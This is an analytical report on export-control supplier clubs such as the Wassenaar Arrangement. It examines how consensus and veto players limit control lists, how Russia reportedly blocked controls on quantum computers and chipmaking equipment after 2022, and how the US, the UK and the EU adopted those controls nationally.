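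Even if members' decisions are not independent, a proposal that needs everyone's consent cannot pass more often than the least willing member accepts proposals. With the rival inside, the pass rate is at most 30 per cent, however well the allies coordinate. It could be close to zero if the rival objects to the proposals that the others want most. Trying again the next year helps little if the same state objects for the same reason. Sponsors may also stop submitting proposals that they expect to fail, which would raise the club's success rate without improving its control list.

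*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of a book on voting rules by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, explains why unanimity is so hard to reach. It describes two things a person weighs when choosing how many members of a group must agree to a decision. One is the harm from decisions that the others take against that person's interests, which falls as the required number rises and disappears at unanimity. The other is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which climbs steeply as unanimity approaches. Members who need only some of the others to agree can replace anyone who asks too much, but under unanimity each member holds "a monopoly of an essential resource", and the most stubborn can expect the best terms.

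In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock also argue that a group should expand as long as the harm outsiders cause exceeds the extra time and effort of making decisions with them inside. For a supplier club, the harm is the outsiders' sales to buyers whom the members have refused. They expect agreement to be harder when members differ sharply, but members of such groups also most fear being outvoted and insist on near unanimity. A club that admits a rival therefore needs a looser voting rule more than a club of allies does, but is less likely to adopt one.

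### Where the new member stands

The effect of another veto depends on what the new member wants. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he examines the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the existing policy. Adding a veto player can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

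Take a scale of strictness from 0 to 10 for controls on some sensor, with the present rule at 3. The existing members' preferred levels lie between 6 and 9, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own level. The member at 6 will accept anything above 3 and below 9, and so will all the others. The club can therefore tighten the rule considerably. The effect of a newcomer depends on its position:

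- At 7, it changes nothing, because it accepts everything that the others already accept. Tsebelis says that the existing veto players "absorb" such a member.
- At 4, it accepts only levels between 3 and 5, so the club can tighten the rule slightly.
- At 2, it wants a looser rule than the present one. No change satisfies everyone, and the rule stays at 3.

The number of members is therefore a poor guide to how easily a club can act. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as veto players multiply and as their positions move apart. Adding twenty more allies with positions between 6 and 9 would harm the club less than adding a single state at 2.

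### Controls on others and controls on the rival

The same state can stand at 7 on one proposal and at 2 on another, depending mainly on whom the control is meant to restrain. A rival may want, like the other members, to keep nuclear technology from a third country or nerve agent ingredients from terrorists, but it will not agree to a control meant to hold back its own armed forces or industry.

An average acceptance rate hides this difference. A rival that accepts 95 per cent of proposals aimed at third parties and 5 per cent of those aimed at itself would accept about 30 per cent overall if 28 per cent of proposals were aimed at third parties. If it joined the club of 41 allies, the success rate of controls on third parties would fall only from 66 to 63 per cent, but the rate for controls on the rival would fall to about 3 per cent.

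Coverage also depends on the target. When the target is a third country, admitting the rival adds coverage because the rival could otherwise supply that country. When the target is the rival itself, membership adds no coverage, since the rival will go on supplying its own army and companies. The allies would then lose depth and get nothing in return. Bargaining cannot easily solve this. Buchanan and Tullock expect hard bargaining to end in agreement when everyone can gain from one, but a control that works by weakening the rival leaves it with nothing to gain unless the others compensate it.

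Admission can also change a club's purpose. CoCom had restricted exports to Russia, but its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, with Russia as a member, could not be directed against any state. According to an early official description, the Arrangement considers only exports to non-members, so a member that refuses a sale to Russia acts on its own.

Proposals are often difficult to sort by target because control lists describe goods, not buyers. A new entry for a laser may be aimed at insurgents but also give governments a legal basis for refusing to supply it to the rival's army. The rival may also want to protect a customer, as China did with Pakistan. Still, some clubs suit a rival better than others. The NSG's safeguards rule exempts the recognised nuclear-weapon states, so Russia and China could accept it without restricting their own purchases. Wassenaar's lists, by contrast, cover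 electronics, sensors and arms that every modern army uses.

### How a frozen list loses value

A veto preserves existing entries on the control list as well as blocking new ones. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis argues that governments with many veto players tend to keep whatever budget they are used to, which means high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. A club with a good list would similarly keep it, at least at first.

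A list becomes less useful as technology changes and new products fall outside its wording. If it loses 10 per cent of its remaining usefulness each year, about 66 per cent is left after four years. In the starting case, this lowers depth from 0.90 to 0.59, close to the 0.60 assumed in the example.

The loss of depth is therefore gradual, while the gain in coverage comes at once. On the day the rival joins, the club is worth 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.87, well above the 0.72 that the allies could achieve alone. If the rival then blocks every update, and the allies would otherwise have kept their list current, the larger club becomes worth less than the allies' own club in just under two years. A government that judged the decision after twelve months would therefore probably call it a success. By the fifth year, the larger club's total value since the rival joined is also lower than the allies would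 have achieved alone.

If the technology moves more slowly, at 2 per cent a year, the larger club stays ahead for more than nine years. This is another reason a rival does less harm in the NSG than in Wassenaar, which amends its lists more often. A complete freeze is the worst case, since even a hostile member may let some updates through.

### Choosing when to admit

Members need a rival's own consent to expel it, so they cannot count on admitting it for the early gain and removing it if it proves obstructive and the list starts to go out of date. An analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls, concluded that Russia would neither vote for its own removal nor leave Wassenaar. Its seat gives it international status and a veto over proposals that could harm its interests, and that veto becomes more valuable to Russia as relations worsen.

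Because admitting a member is so hard to reverse, waiting has value. Suppose officials think there is a 70 per cent chance that a candidate will be cooperative and leave depth at 0.85, and a 30 per cent chance that it will be obstructive and reduce depth to 0.60. With coverage at 0.97, admitting it now has an expected value of 0.75, slightly above the current 0.72. But if officials could learn which kind of candidate it was by waiting a year, they could admit only a cooperative one, and the expected value from then on would be 0.79. Compared with admitting it now, they would lose 0.03 in the first year and gain 0.04 in every later year.

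Delaying admission may reveal less about a candidate than this suggests. A candidate has good reason to behave well until it is admitted, and a state's interests can change long afterwards. Russia had been in Wassenaar for almost 26 years when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Waiting also has drawbacks that the example leaves out. The candidate goes on exporting freely and may lose interest in joining, as SIPRI says China did.

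The allies should agree on the strictest list they want before they admit a newcomer, since they can then veto any attempt to weaken it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom similarly argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that agreements tend to become deeper if they begin with a few committed states and admit others later. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with an example of eleven states ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven vote by majority on one common limit, the sixth state's preference wins. If only the five most willing take part, the third state's preference wins, and the limit is much stricter.

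Supplier clubs differ from this model because they decide by consensus instead of majority vote. Consensus protects the founders' list better, since later members cannot outvote the founders and weaken it. But the least willing member, rather than the median one, then decides how much further the club can go.

### Whether breadth has to cost depth

Gilligan thinks the trade-off is much less common than people assume. He argues that it arises when every member must adopt the same policy. If limits can differ, two states that have agreed to pollute a shared sea very little have no reason to relax their limits when a third that wants to pollute more joins. All three can gain if the third accepts a looser limit that is still below what it would have chosen alone.

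Gilligan illustrates this with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four cuts the total to about 3.5, with the fifth still emitting 2. A treaty among all five, with a separate limit for each, cuts it to about 2.2. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances also let its members' levels differ, and Gilligan finds no sign that its negotiators worried about too many states joining.

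In Gilligan's model, no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it, so a state cannot refuse and still benefit from the others' cuts. He acknowledges that real treaties seldom work this way. The model also covers only a single negotiation, whereas a supplier club has to renew its agreement whenever technology changes.

His argument partly fits supplier clubs. Members make their own licensing decisions, so a lenient newcomer does not oblige anyone else to approve a sale. But the control list is a common minimum that all members have promised to apply, and a rival's veto over that list reduces depth. A state that controls an extra item alone may only lose the sale to a competitor, whereas a state that cuts its pollution alone helps regardless of what the others do.

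Allies can get around a rival's veto if they make nearly all of an item between them. They can then each adopt the same controls on it, even though the rival controls a shorter list of items. But the rival's membership adds the least coverage for those items. Where the rival is a major supplier, the control won't work without its agreement, so its veto does the most harm.

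## How Russia's veto works on the Wassenaar lists

Russia has been a hostile member of the Wassenaar Arrangement since February 2022, when it invaded Ukraine, another member. It has since reportedly blocked controls on quantum computers, semiconductor manufacturing equipment, and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), but it has agreed to many other changes to the lists. Some of the blocked proposals were already moving slowly before the war, so Russia did not cause all of the delay.

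### Where an objection takes effect

Russia can stop a proposal well before the December plenary. According to the secretariat's description, published by the World Trade Organization, the plenary acts on recommendations from subsidiary bodies, and the Experts Group handles the lists. If Russia still objects after the summer negotiations, the experts have no agreed text to recommend.

Suppose a government proposes an entry for quantum computers. It has to define which machines are covered, for example by setting a minimum number of qubits (the basic units of such a computer) and a maximum error rate. Another member may object that the entry would cover machines that universities already share across borders, and the sponsor can adjust the numbers until that member is satisfied. But a member that wants no entry at all can make the same objection and reject every revision. Other delegations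 may need a year or more to tell whether a member wants different numbers or no entry at all.

An objection stops only the proposal it concerns, and the plenary can still adopt everything else. Russia could have blocked every change since the invasion, as a few members did in individual years before 2014, but it has allowed some every year.

### What passed and what stalled

Because of the pandemic, the December 2022 plenary was the first regular one since 2019. Members submitted 105 proposals that year, compared with an average of about 60 a year before 2014. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) lists new controls on supersonic flight technology and on rim-driven electric motors, which can propel submarines. Members also updated entries on high-performance computers, certain lasers, grenades and equipment for jamming satellite navigation.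 Neither the statement nor Brockmann's review of the year gives the number of proposals that passed.

Russia also let the club confirm some earlier controls in 2022, when members removed the "validity notes" from entries on sub-orbital craft, technology for lawfully intercepting communications, and digital investigation tools. Proposals on quantum technologies, additive manufacturing, communications interception and drone jamming remained under discussion.

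In November 2023, members added a control on equipment for producing certain electronic components, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023). They also updated controls on high-performance electronics and clarified entries on sonar, optical sensors, encryption and some rocket propulsion technologies. But they could not agree on controls for the main emerging technologies. Brockmann writes that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies. In March, the Netherlands, home of the leading maker of chip lithography machines, had said it would propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, but its trade minister expected that Russia might block them.

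The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports a new control on technology for producing the metal alloy powders used in high-performance 3D printing. Members also added sub-orbital spacecraft and their components to the military list, and clarified an entry on coated wafers for semiconductor manufacturing. So Russia has not blocked every change related to chips or 3D printing. Still, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) says the clubs made only a limited number of changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour had made agreement difficult.

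The chair's statement for 2025 is the first since the invasion that lists no new controls. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the updates covered seabed survey equipment, parachutes, ceramic composites, lasers and cameras, and members also removed some underwater vision and lighting systems from the lists. The statement gives only examples of the changes, so members may have made a minor addition that it leaves out.

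An update can loosen a control as well as tighten it, since governments often raise a threshold to release products that have become common. The chairs rarely say whether an entry was tightened or loosened, so a long list of updates could include many relaxations.

The disputed technologies were still missing from the Wassenaar lists after the 2025 plenary, although the EU had by then put many of them on its own list. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which reports on a European Parliament research briefing, includes quantum technology, advanced computing circuits, and equipment for making and testing semiconductors among the items Russia had blocked. A further EU update in September 2026 shows how specific such proposals can be. It covers equipment for cleaning single wafers and for inspecting the masks used to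 print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, according to The Brussels Times.

South Korea chairs the next plenary, due in Vienna in December 2026. No public statement of its outcome seems to have appeared by 5 December. If members announce no new controls, as in 2025, the 2025 result will look less like an exception.

### How outsiders know about the veto

Wassenaar's members deliberate in confidence. The chair's statement describes what they agreed on but omits proposals that failed, so there is no public record of who objected to which text or why.

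For several years, much of the public evidence came from a few people. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) says it "is reported" that Russia has blocked important controls on emerging technologies. Its source is Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official who testified to the US Senate in February 2023. All but one of the EU's 27 member states belong to Wassenaar, so their delegations had watched the negotiations. The Commission presumably cited Wolf because his account was public and theirs was confidential.

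Later accounts are sometimes less careful. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* refers to the White Paper in stating that Russia has used its veto since 2022 to block updates to the Wassenaar list. Taken literally, this is wrong, because members have updated the list every year. The White Paper's narrower complaint was about new controls on emerging technologies.

The evidence is better for quantum technology than for chipmaking equipment. Brockmann's source for the blocked American quantum proposals is a public conversation with Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, who would have known what his delegation had proposed. For chipmaking equipment, the Dutch minister made only a forecast, before the Netherlands had submitted anything.

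Official and expert accounts have since become more definite. In its September 2025 text, the Commission blames Russia directly, without the qualifier "reported". SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of developments in 2025, also attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto. It is therefore reasonably certain that Russia has blocked proposals, but much less certain how many it blocked, how close they were to agreement, and whether any other member also objected.

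### Why Russia might object

The governments and researchers who describe the veto cite no Russian explanation for it, so Russia's motives have to be inferred from its situation and from the changes it has accepted.

Sanctions give Russia a motive, though a limited one, to block new Wassenaar entries. In 2022 the United States, the EU and other supporters of Ukraine restricted trade with Russia, and Brockmann notes that they based their lists of banned dual-use goods partly on the clubs' control lists. A new Wassenaar entry could therefore become a new restriction on Russia. But the same governments can also ban exports of unlisted goods to Russia whenever they like, so blocking an entry doesn't prevent them from restricting the item.

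Russia may care more about members that have not joined the sanctions, such as India and Türkiye. If Wassenaar adds an item, these countries are also expected to require a licence to export it, including to Russian buyers. Russia can prevent this by vetoing the addition. The benefit is probably small for now, since neither country is a major maker of quantum computers or advanced chipmaking equipment, though both could become transit points for such goods.

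Some of Russia's objections have no obvious connection with trade. The MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group again failed to agree on public statements in 2023, and Brockmann found that Russia would accept very few states as chairs of the clubs it belongs to. This looks more like retaliation or a demand for status than a defence of Russian industry. Russia may object to list proposals for the same reasons, especially those that matter most to the United States.

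Russia may also want to help China, on which it increasingly depends. The Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment followed close coordination with the United States, which was trying to limit China's access to advanced chips, so blocking a similar entry in Wassenaar would benefit China. This is speculation, however, and Russia would have its own reasons to oppose the entry even if China had not asked for anything.

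No single motive explains Russia's whole record. Nine months after the invasion, Russia accepted new controls on submarine motors and supersonic flight, though both have clear military uses. It may not have needed to buy these goods, or it may have wanted to keep others from buying them too. Its experts may also have approved the text before the war and seen no reason to reopen it.

### Montenegro and the other applicants

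Russia can also veto new members, and Montenegro says Russia has done so. Montenegro began trying to join about ten years ago. It has since entered NATO, over Russian opposition, and is a candidate for EU membership. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a reprint of a Radio Free Europe report, quotes a government document saying Russia has been obstructing new members "for some time". The government says it has met all the formal conditions. The Russian embassy did not answer questions about the case.

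Montenegro is probably not the only country held up this way. The European Commission has reported that one member, which it did not name, blocked Albania from completing its accession. Albania, like Montenegro, belongs to NATO. But the military analyst Aleksandar Radić says Serbia is also on the waiting list, and Serbia has stayed out of NATO and kept friendly relations with Russia. If Russia is holding up Serbia too, it may oppose any enlargement. Serbia could equally be waiting because another member has doubts.

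Montenegro's wait also started well before the invasion. It was still outside Wassenaar when India was admitted in 2017, so the war cannot explain the whole delay. Either Montenegro was not ready in the early years or a member was already objecting.

The other members have lost little coverage. Montenegro's law refers to the Wassenaar lists, and Radić says the country already follows the club's rules and publishes better export reports than some members do. Montenegro has lost more, because joining Wassenaar is one of its tasks on the way to EU membership and it cannot complete that task without Russia's consent. Radić thinks the EU should make allowances for this. The case shows that a club's rules can give a rival influence over states outside the club.

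### How much would have stalled without Russia

Even before the war, members could take up to three years to add a new technology. In October 2022, Wassenaar's secretariat expected that members would probably need more time on the pending proposals for quantum technologies, additive manufacturing, interception and drone jamming, whatever the geopolitical situation. By the end of 2023, members had been discussing controls on key emerging technologies for several years.

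These subjects are difficult for technical reasons. Brockmann stresses that it is inherently hard to write a lasting entry for an emerging technology, a problem members already had with ordinary computers in the 1990s. A low threshold for quantum computers would burden researchers, while a high one might cover no machine that anyone can buy.

The pandemic had also slowed work on the lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021) describes amendments to a list for "2019–2020", which implies that members issued no new list in 2020. Technical talks continued, partly by video, but governments lost at least one chance to adopt proposals they had already prepared.

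Some of the semiconductor controls that the United States wanted would have been hard to agree on even without Russia's veto. In October 2022 the United States unilaterally restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in order to hold back China. Some members that accept controls on weapons technology may not want to join a technological contest with China. Brockmann complains that critics of the clubs often conflate controlling weapons technology with holding back a rival. It is unfair to call a club deadlocked because it failed to do something that many of its members never joined it to do.

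But by 2025 most of these explanations had weakened. In May, the EU's member states told the Commission that they had all committed to controlling items beyond the agreed Wassenaar list. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), which reports on an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes the quantum controls of the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and other partners as largely harmonised. These governments must have settled most of the technical questions, since they had written nearly the same rules into their own laws. Yet the December 2025 plenary announced nothing on quantum technology.

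Russia was therefore probably a minor cause of the delay in 2022 and the main one by 2025. By then the wording was no longer the problem, and too few members remained outside the allies' common position to explain the failure without Russia. One or two other states may also have objected. Brockmann wrote in his 2023 review that "one or a small number" of members were blocking decisions on chairs, and the same could be true of the lists.

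### The record of the other clubs

If Russia were the only obstacle, the Australia Group should have amended its lists much faster than the other clubs, because neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Brockmann's reviews of 2022 and 2023 allow a rough comparison:

| Club | Rivals inside | Changes in 2022 | Changes in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | None | Added four marine toxins; deleted cholera toxin; renamed some pathogens | Added one chemical weapons ingredient; set a detection limit for toxic gas monitors |
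| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Russia and China | Two small technical changes | Added heavy-water processes and equipment; narrowed or clarified several entries |
| MTCR | Russia | A few editorial changes and clarifications | Some changes, which the EU later copied |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Russia | Added submarine motors and supersonic flight technology; many updates | Added equipment for making electronic components; several updates |

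The Australia Group did not change its lists much more than the other clubs did. Poisons and pathogens change more slowly than electronics, so it probably had less to update, and a count of amendments is a poor measure of whether a club keeps up with its field. But there are no reports of a member blocking the Australia Group's proposals for political reasons.

The NSG is a better test of whether rivals obstruct everything. It includes both Russia and China, yet in 2023 it added controls on methods and equipment for producing heavy water, which some reactors need and which can help a country make plutonium. Both countries already have nuclear weapons, so they could agree to these controls without giving up much. The amendments were small, but they fit the expectation that a rival's veto does less damage where members still share a purpose.

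The MTCR seems to have done worst at maintaining its list. In 2022 its members agreed only on editorial changes and clarifications. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) refers to a revised missile list from March 2024 and a revised NSG dual-use list from July 2024, so work continued in both clubs. But when the EU updated its own list in September 2026, The Brussels Times mentioned 2025 decisions by the other three clubs and none by the MTCR, so the MTCR may have made no substantial change in 2025.

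Wassenaar has had less trouble choosing a chair than the MTCR and the NSG, so its administration has run more smoothly. Brazil had to chair both of those clubs for 2023–24 because Russia would accept so few alternatives. Wassenaar's chair passed from India to Italy, then to Japan and South Korea, and the last three have all imposed sanctions on Russia. But the veto on additions has hurt Wassenaar more than the other two clubs, because its lists cover the fastest-moving technologies.

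### Fewer Americans at the table

Since 2025 the United States has added to Wassenaar's difficulties. SIPRI describes the country as a leading member of all four clubs "until recently". In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its officials' contacts with foreign governments.

A government that sends fewer experts can still object to a text, but it will find it harder to defend its own proposals or persuade a doubtful member. The United States sponsored the quantum proposals that Russia reportedly blocked, and its engineers and officials know some of the controlled industries better than anyone else. Other members can take over part of this work. The Netherlands, for example, has chaired the Experts Group since January 2025 and has its own expertise in chipmaking equipment.

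Nine months after the restriction, a plenary announced no new controls for the first time since the invasion. The restriction may have contributed, but Russia's objections alone could have produced the same result. An American delegation at full strength could not have overruled Russia, though it might have saved smaller additions that Russia did not care about or that stalled because nobody had time to redraft them. Washington can restore its delegation whenever it chooses, but the other members cannot remove Russia's veto.

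### Neither paralysed nor working normally

Russia and the other Wassenaar members reached consensus on new controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and on updates in 2025. They also still exchange information on arms transfers and on how they enforce their controls. Critics who call Wassenaar paralysed are describing its response to new technology, as when The Quantum Insider writes of a "collapse of consensus". Talks that led to no decision have also been useful. According to SIPRI, members used Wassenaar to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing that governments later adopted nationally. Without those meetings, the allies might have written less compatible rules.

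SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* (2024) concluded that in 2023 the three clubs that include Russia were "still able to function effectively". That is too generous if it means that the lists kept up with technology. The number of amendments is a poor measure of that, because many are trivial even in a good year, and a plenary could adopt dozens of them and still leave out the machine that matters most. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2018), from well before the invasion, includes the removal of an extra full stop and the insertion of a hyphen in the name of an explosive.

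The lists have therefore weakened mainly in a few fields where the technology is moving fastest and an early control would be worth most. In those fields, a Wassenaar member that does not follow the allies' national controls has made no commitment to require a licence. Entries for established goods remain in force and members still maintain them, so most exporters will have noticed little difference.

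## How other members adopt controls that Russia blocks

Russia has kept advanced quantum computers off Wassenaar's control lists, but most members now require a licence to export them under their own laws. This approach, known as "Wassenaar minus one" (controls that every member except Russia accepts), began in 2024 with separate national lists. The United States then offered easier trade to countries whose controls matched its own, and in 2025 the EU added many of the items Russia had blocked to a list that binds all 27 member states.

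### National lists in 2024

Governments did not need Russia's consent to add their own controls. CSIS dates France's controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors to 2 February 2024. Britain followed on 11 March and included additive manufacturing. Canada, Italy, Spain and Australia tightened their controls between June and August. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Finland did so in September, and Norway in October.

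Japan described its controls as a supplement to Wassenaar. Norway pointed out that such controls depend on as many countries as possible adopting the same ones, because exporters and buyers can otherwise get round them.

Separate lists were a particular problem inside the EU, where goods move freely between member states. A dealer could buy a machine in a country that controlled it, take it to one that did not, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, warned of such loopholes in May 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*. EU law partly remedies this by letting a member state require a licence for an item on another member state's published list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. But each government decides whether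 to do so, and a dealer can still export through one that has not.

### The American licence exception

The American controls of 6 September 2024 gave other countries a reason to copy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) tightened several existing entries and created 18 new ones, covering quantum computers and their components, metal 3D printers, some chipmaking technology, and related software. Exporters need a licence to send these items to any country, including allies.

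Officials presume approval of applications for one group of countries, presume refusal for countries of concern, including Russia and China, and judge applications for all other destinations case by case. According to the trade lawyer John Barker, in *Commerce implements export controls on semiconductor, additive manufacturing and quantum computing items*, the first group consists of Wassenaar's members except Russia, Malta and very few others.

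An exporter can skip the application if the destination has an equivalent control on the same item. Officials call this License Exception IEC, for "implemented export controls". The Bureau compares the other country's technical thresholds with its own for each item and publishes the results in a table, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). On 2 December 2024 it showed large differences between items:

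| Item | Eligible countries besides the US | Some allies not yet eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 14 | South Korea, Sweden |
| Certain dry-etching tools for advanced chips | 14 | South Korea, Sweden |
| Technology for making gate-all-around transistors, used in the newest chips | 13 | South Korea, New Zealand |
| Powerful cooling systems for quantum computers | 6 | Japan, France, Canada |
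| Metal 3D printers | 5 | Germany, Japan, France |
| Masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography | 5 | Germany, Japan, South Korea |

The Bureau sometimes let a country qualify for only part of an entry. France, for example, qualified for the chips that control a quantum computer at very low temperatures but not for the amplifiers in the same entry. Finland qualified for every item on 17 September, two days after its new export control law took effect.

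Nobody can veto controls under this system because it requires no collective decision. A government that dislikes the American wording can keep its own, and American exporters will then have to apply for licences to sell to its companies. But the United States alone decides which foreign controls count as equivalent, so its partners have less influence over the terms than they have in Wassenaar.

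A government acting alone can also set its own exceptions. The American rule lets quantum specialists from China and other countries of concern keep working with controlled technology in the United States if their employers report it each year. The Bureau thought requiring licences for these employees would be "devastating" to progress in the field.

Officially, the United States has not given up on Wassenaar. American law requires the government to go on seeking multilateral adoption of these controls.

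### The EU's common list

Annex I of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation is a control list that applies in every member state. The European Commission can amend it through a delegated act, a law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within two months. Article 17(1) of the regulation requires these amendments to conform to commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the supplier clubs, or to treaties they have ratified.

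Until 2025, the Commission used delegated acts to copy changes that the clubs had formally adopted. Its White Paper of January 2024 suggested that the same power might also cover items that a few members had blocked, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. In May 2024, the Council called for further analysis of an act "temporarily introducing new items" that reflected the member states' commitments in the clubs. Export Compliance Daily understood this as a plan for a new law, but the Commission eventually used its existing power.

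On 23 May 2025 the member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The word "also" may have been included because Cyprus is the only EU country outside Wassenaar. The Commission sent the documents to the Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted national experts on 12 June and adopted Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 on 8 September. The Parliament had until 8 November to object, and the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* records. That was just under six months after the member states' notice.

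The new items are numbered in a "500 series", which separates them from entries the clubs have agreed on. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists additions under 16 such headings. The additions include quantum computers and the equipment to cool and test them, tools for lithography, etching and deposition, some advanced chips and computers containing them, metal 3D printers, and high-temperature coating technology.

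### The legal objection

The Commission acknowledges in its explanatory memorandum that Wassenaar had "not yet" added these items to its list. *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius, 2026) describes the Commission's move as a notable departure from earlier practice, because the Commission has limited scope to introduce controls on its own.

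One objection is that Wassenaar decides by consensus, so a control that Russia has vetoed is only a promise among some of its members, not a Wassenaar commitment. If such a promise is enough, Article 17(1) hardly limits the Commission when the EU member states agree. According to WorldECR, the Commission itself had said that the EU could not adopt uniform controls independently of the clubs, except on cybersurveillance.

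The article's wording supports the Commission's reading, because it refers to commitments that states have accepted and does not expressly require the club to have adopted them. All 27 governments agreed, so the Commission did not impose a control on an unwilling state. But an exporter could still argue in court that the Commission exceeded its powers, and no court seems to have ruled on the question. The Commission's reading is defensible, though changing the regulation to allow such controls explicitly would be safer. Ghebregergis and colleagues expect a planned review of the regulation to consider faster ways for the EU to act on its own.

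The EU route also depends on unanimity. The Commission relied on a notice that every member state had accepted the controls, so a single government could probably have prevented this use of Article 17(1) by refusing to accept them. Russia has no say in that decision, but a future EU government with close ties to Russia or China would have one.

### The 2026 update

A year later, on 14 September 2026, the European Commission announced another update, which again went beyond the club's own decisions to include commitments that member states had made within Wassenaar, The Brussels Times reports. The EU published Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 on 19 November, and it took effect the next day, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The regulation extended the 500-series entry for chipmaking equipment to more tools, including those that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium. It also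 expanded the series' list of integrated circuits and added semiconductor power switches.

The Commission's power to adopt these acts originally ran for five years from 9 September 2021. In July 2026, the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argued for a tacit five-year extension and described the earlier use of Wassenaar commitments as part of keeping the list up to date. The 2026 update came out days after the first period ended, so it presumably depends on the extension. The practice began as an emergency measure but now looks like a regular part of the EU's annual revision.

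### A quantum computer in three jurisdictions

Quantum computers show how a blocked proposal becomes law. After the proposals stalled at Wassenaar, the allies acted separately:

| Jurisdiction | First control | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| EU | French national control, 2 February 2024 | EU-wide entry 4A506, 15 November 2025 |
| United Kingdom | National control, 11 March 2024 | New 500-series entry, 16 December 2025 |
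| United States | Entry 4A906, 6 September 2024 | Licence exception extended to more countries that autumn |

The American entry covers machines with at least 34 working qubits that are connected and fully controllable. It also sets a maximum error rate for a basic operation on two qubits, because a small machine with very accurate qubits may be easier to scale up than a larger one with poor qubits. The permitted error rate rises with the number of qubits, since bigger machines can do more to correct or reduce errors, and levels off at about one in a hundred at around 2,000 qubits.

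Under the December 2024 table, an American company that builds a machine meeting this definition can ship it to Japan without an individual licence. The company has to apply for a licence to ship it to South Korea, but will probably get approval. An application to ship it to China will probably fail.

A French company needed a national licence from early 2024 and has needed one under the EU list since November 2025. The EU has its own general authorisation, which covers exports of most listed items to trusted destinations. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) names eight destinations, including Japan, Britain and the United States. South Korea is not among them, so the French company also has to apply. A British company is now subject to an entry modelled on the EU's, which replaced the national entry Britain introduced in 2024.

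An Indian or Turkish company needs a licence only if its government has chosen to copy the control.

### Faster controls, with gaps

National lists allowed members to control quantum computers sooner than Wassenaar, which still has no entry for them. In October 2022, Wassenaar's secretariat said that members needed longer to discuss quantum computers. France controlled them about 16 months later, and the United States about 23 months later. The EU as a whole took 37 months, which is no faster than Wassenaar at its slowest. The allies' controls also go further than any that Russia would have accepted.

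Once the EU list took effect, at least 33 of Wassenaar's 42 members controlled exports of quantum computers: the 26 that belong to the EU, plus the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, Norway and New Zealand. The other nine are Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Some of them may have adopted similar controls since, but the term "minus one" exaggerates the breadth of the agreement.

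The EU list also filled some gaps in the American table. In December 2024, Germany, home to several leading makers of metal 3D printers, was not eligible for the American exception for those printers. Since November 2025, German exporters have needed a licence for them under the EU entry.

Controls differ even among countries that agree on the aim. Pillsbury warns that American, British and EU controls differ in scope, so a company that sells from all three has to classify its products three times. The entry numbers can also be misleading, because the American and EU entries for quantum computers differ by one digit, but the United States put its etching controls inside an older entry while the EU created a new one. CSIS reports that the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU has said smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules.

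Members also lose information. Wassenaar's system for reporting refusals is built around its agreed lists, so Japan has no duty under that system to warn India when it refuses to sell someone a quantum computer. Allies can still tell one another about such refusals, but the buyer is most likely to try a supplier outside that group next. SIPRI warns that controls adopted outside the clubs also disrupt the shared work of assessing technologies and coordinating national rules.

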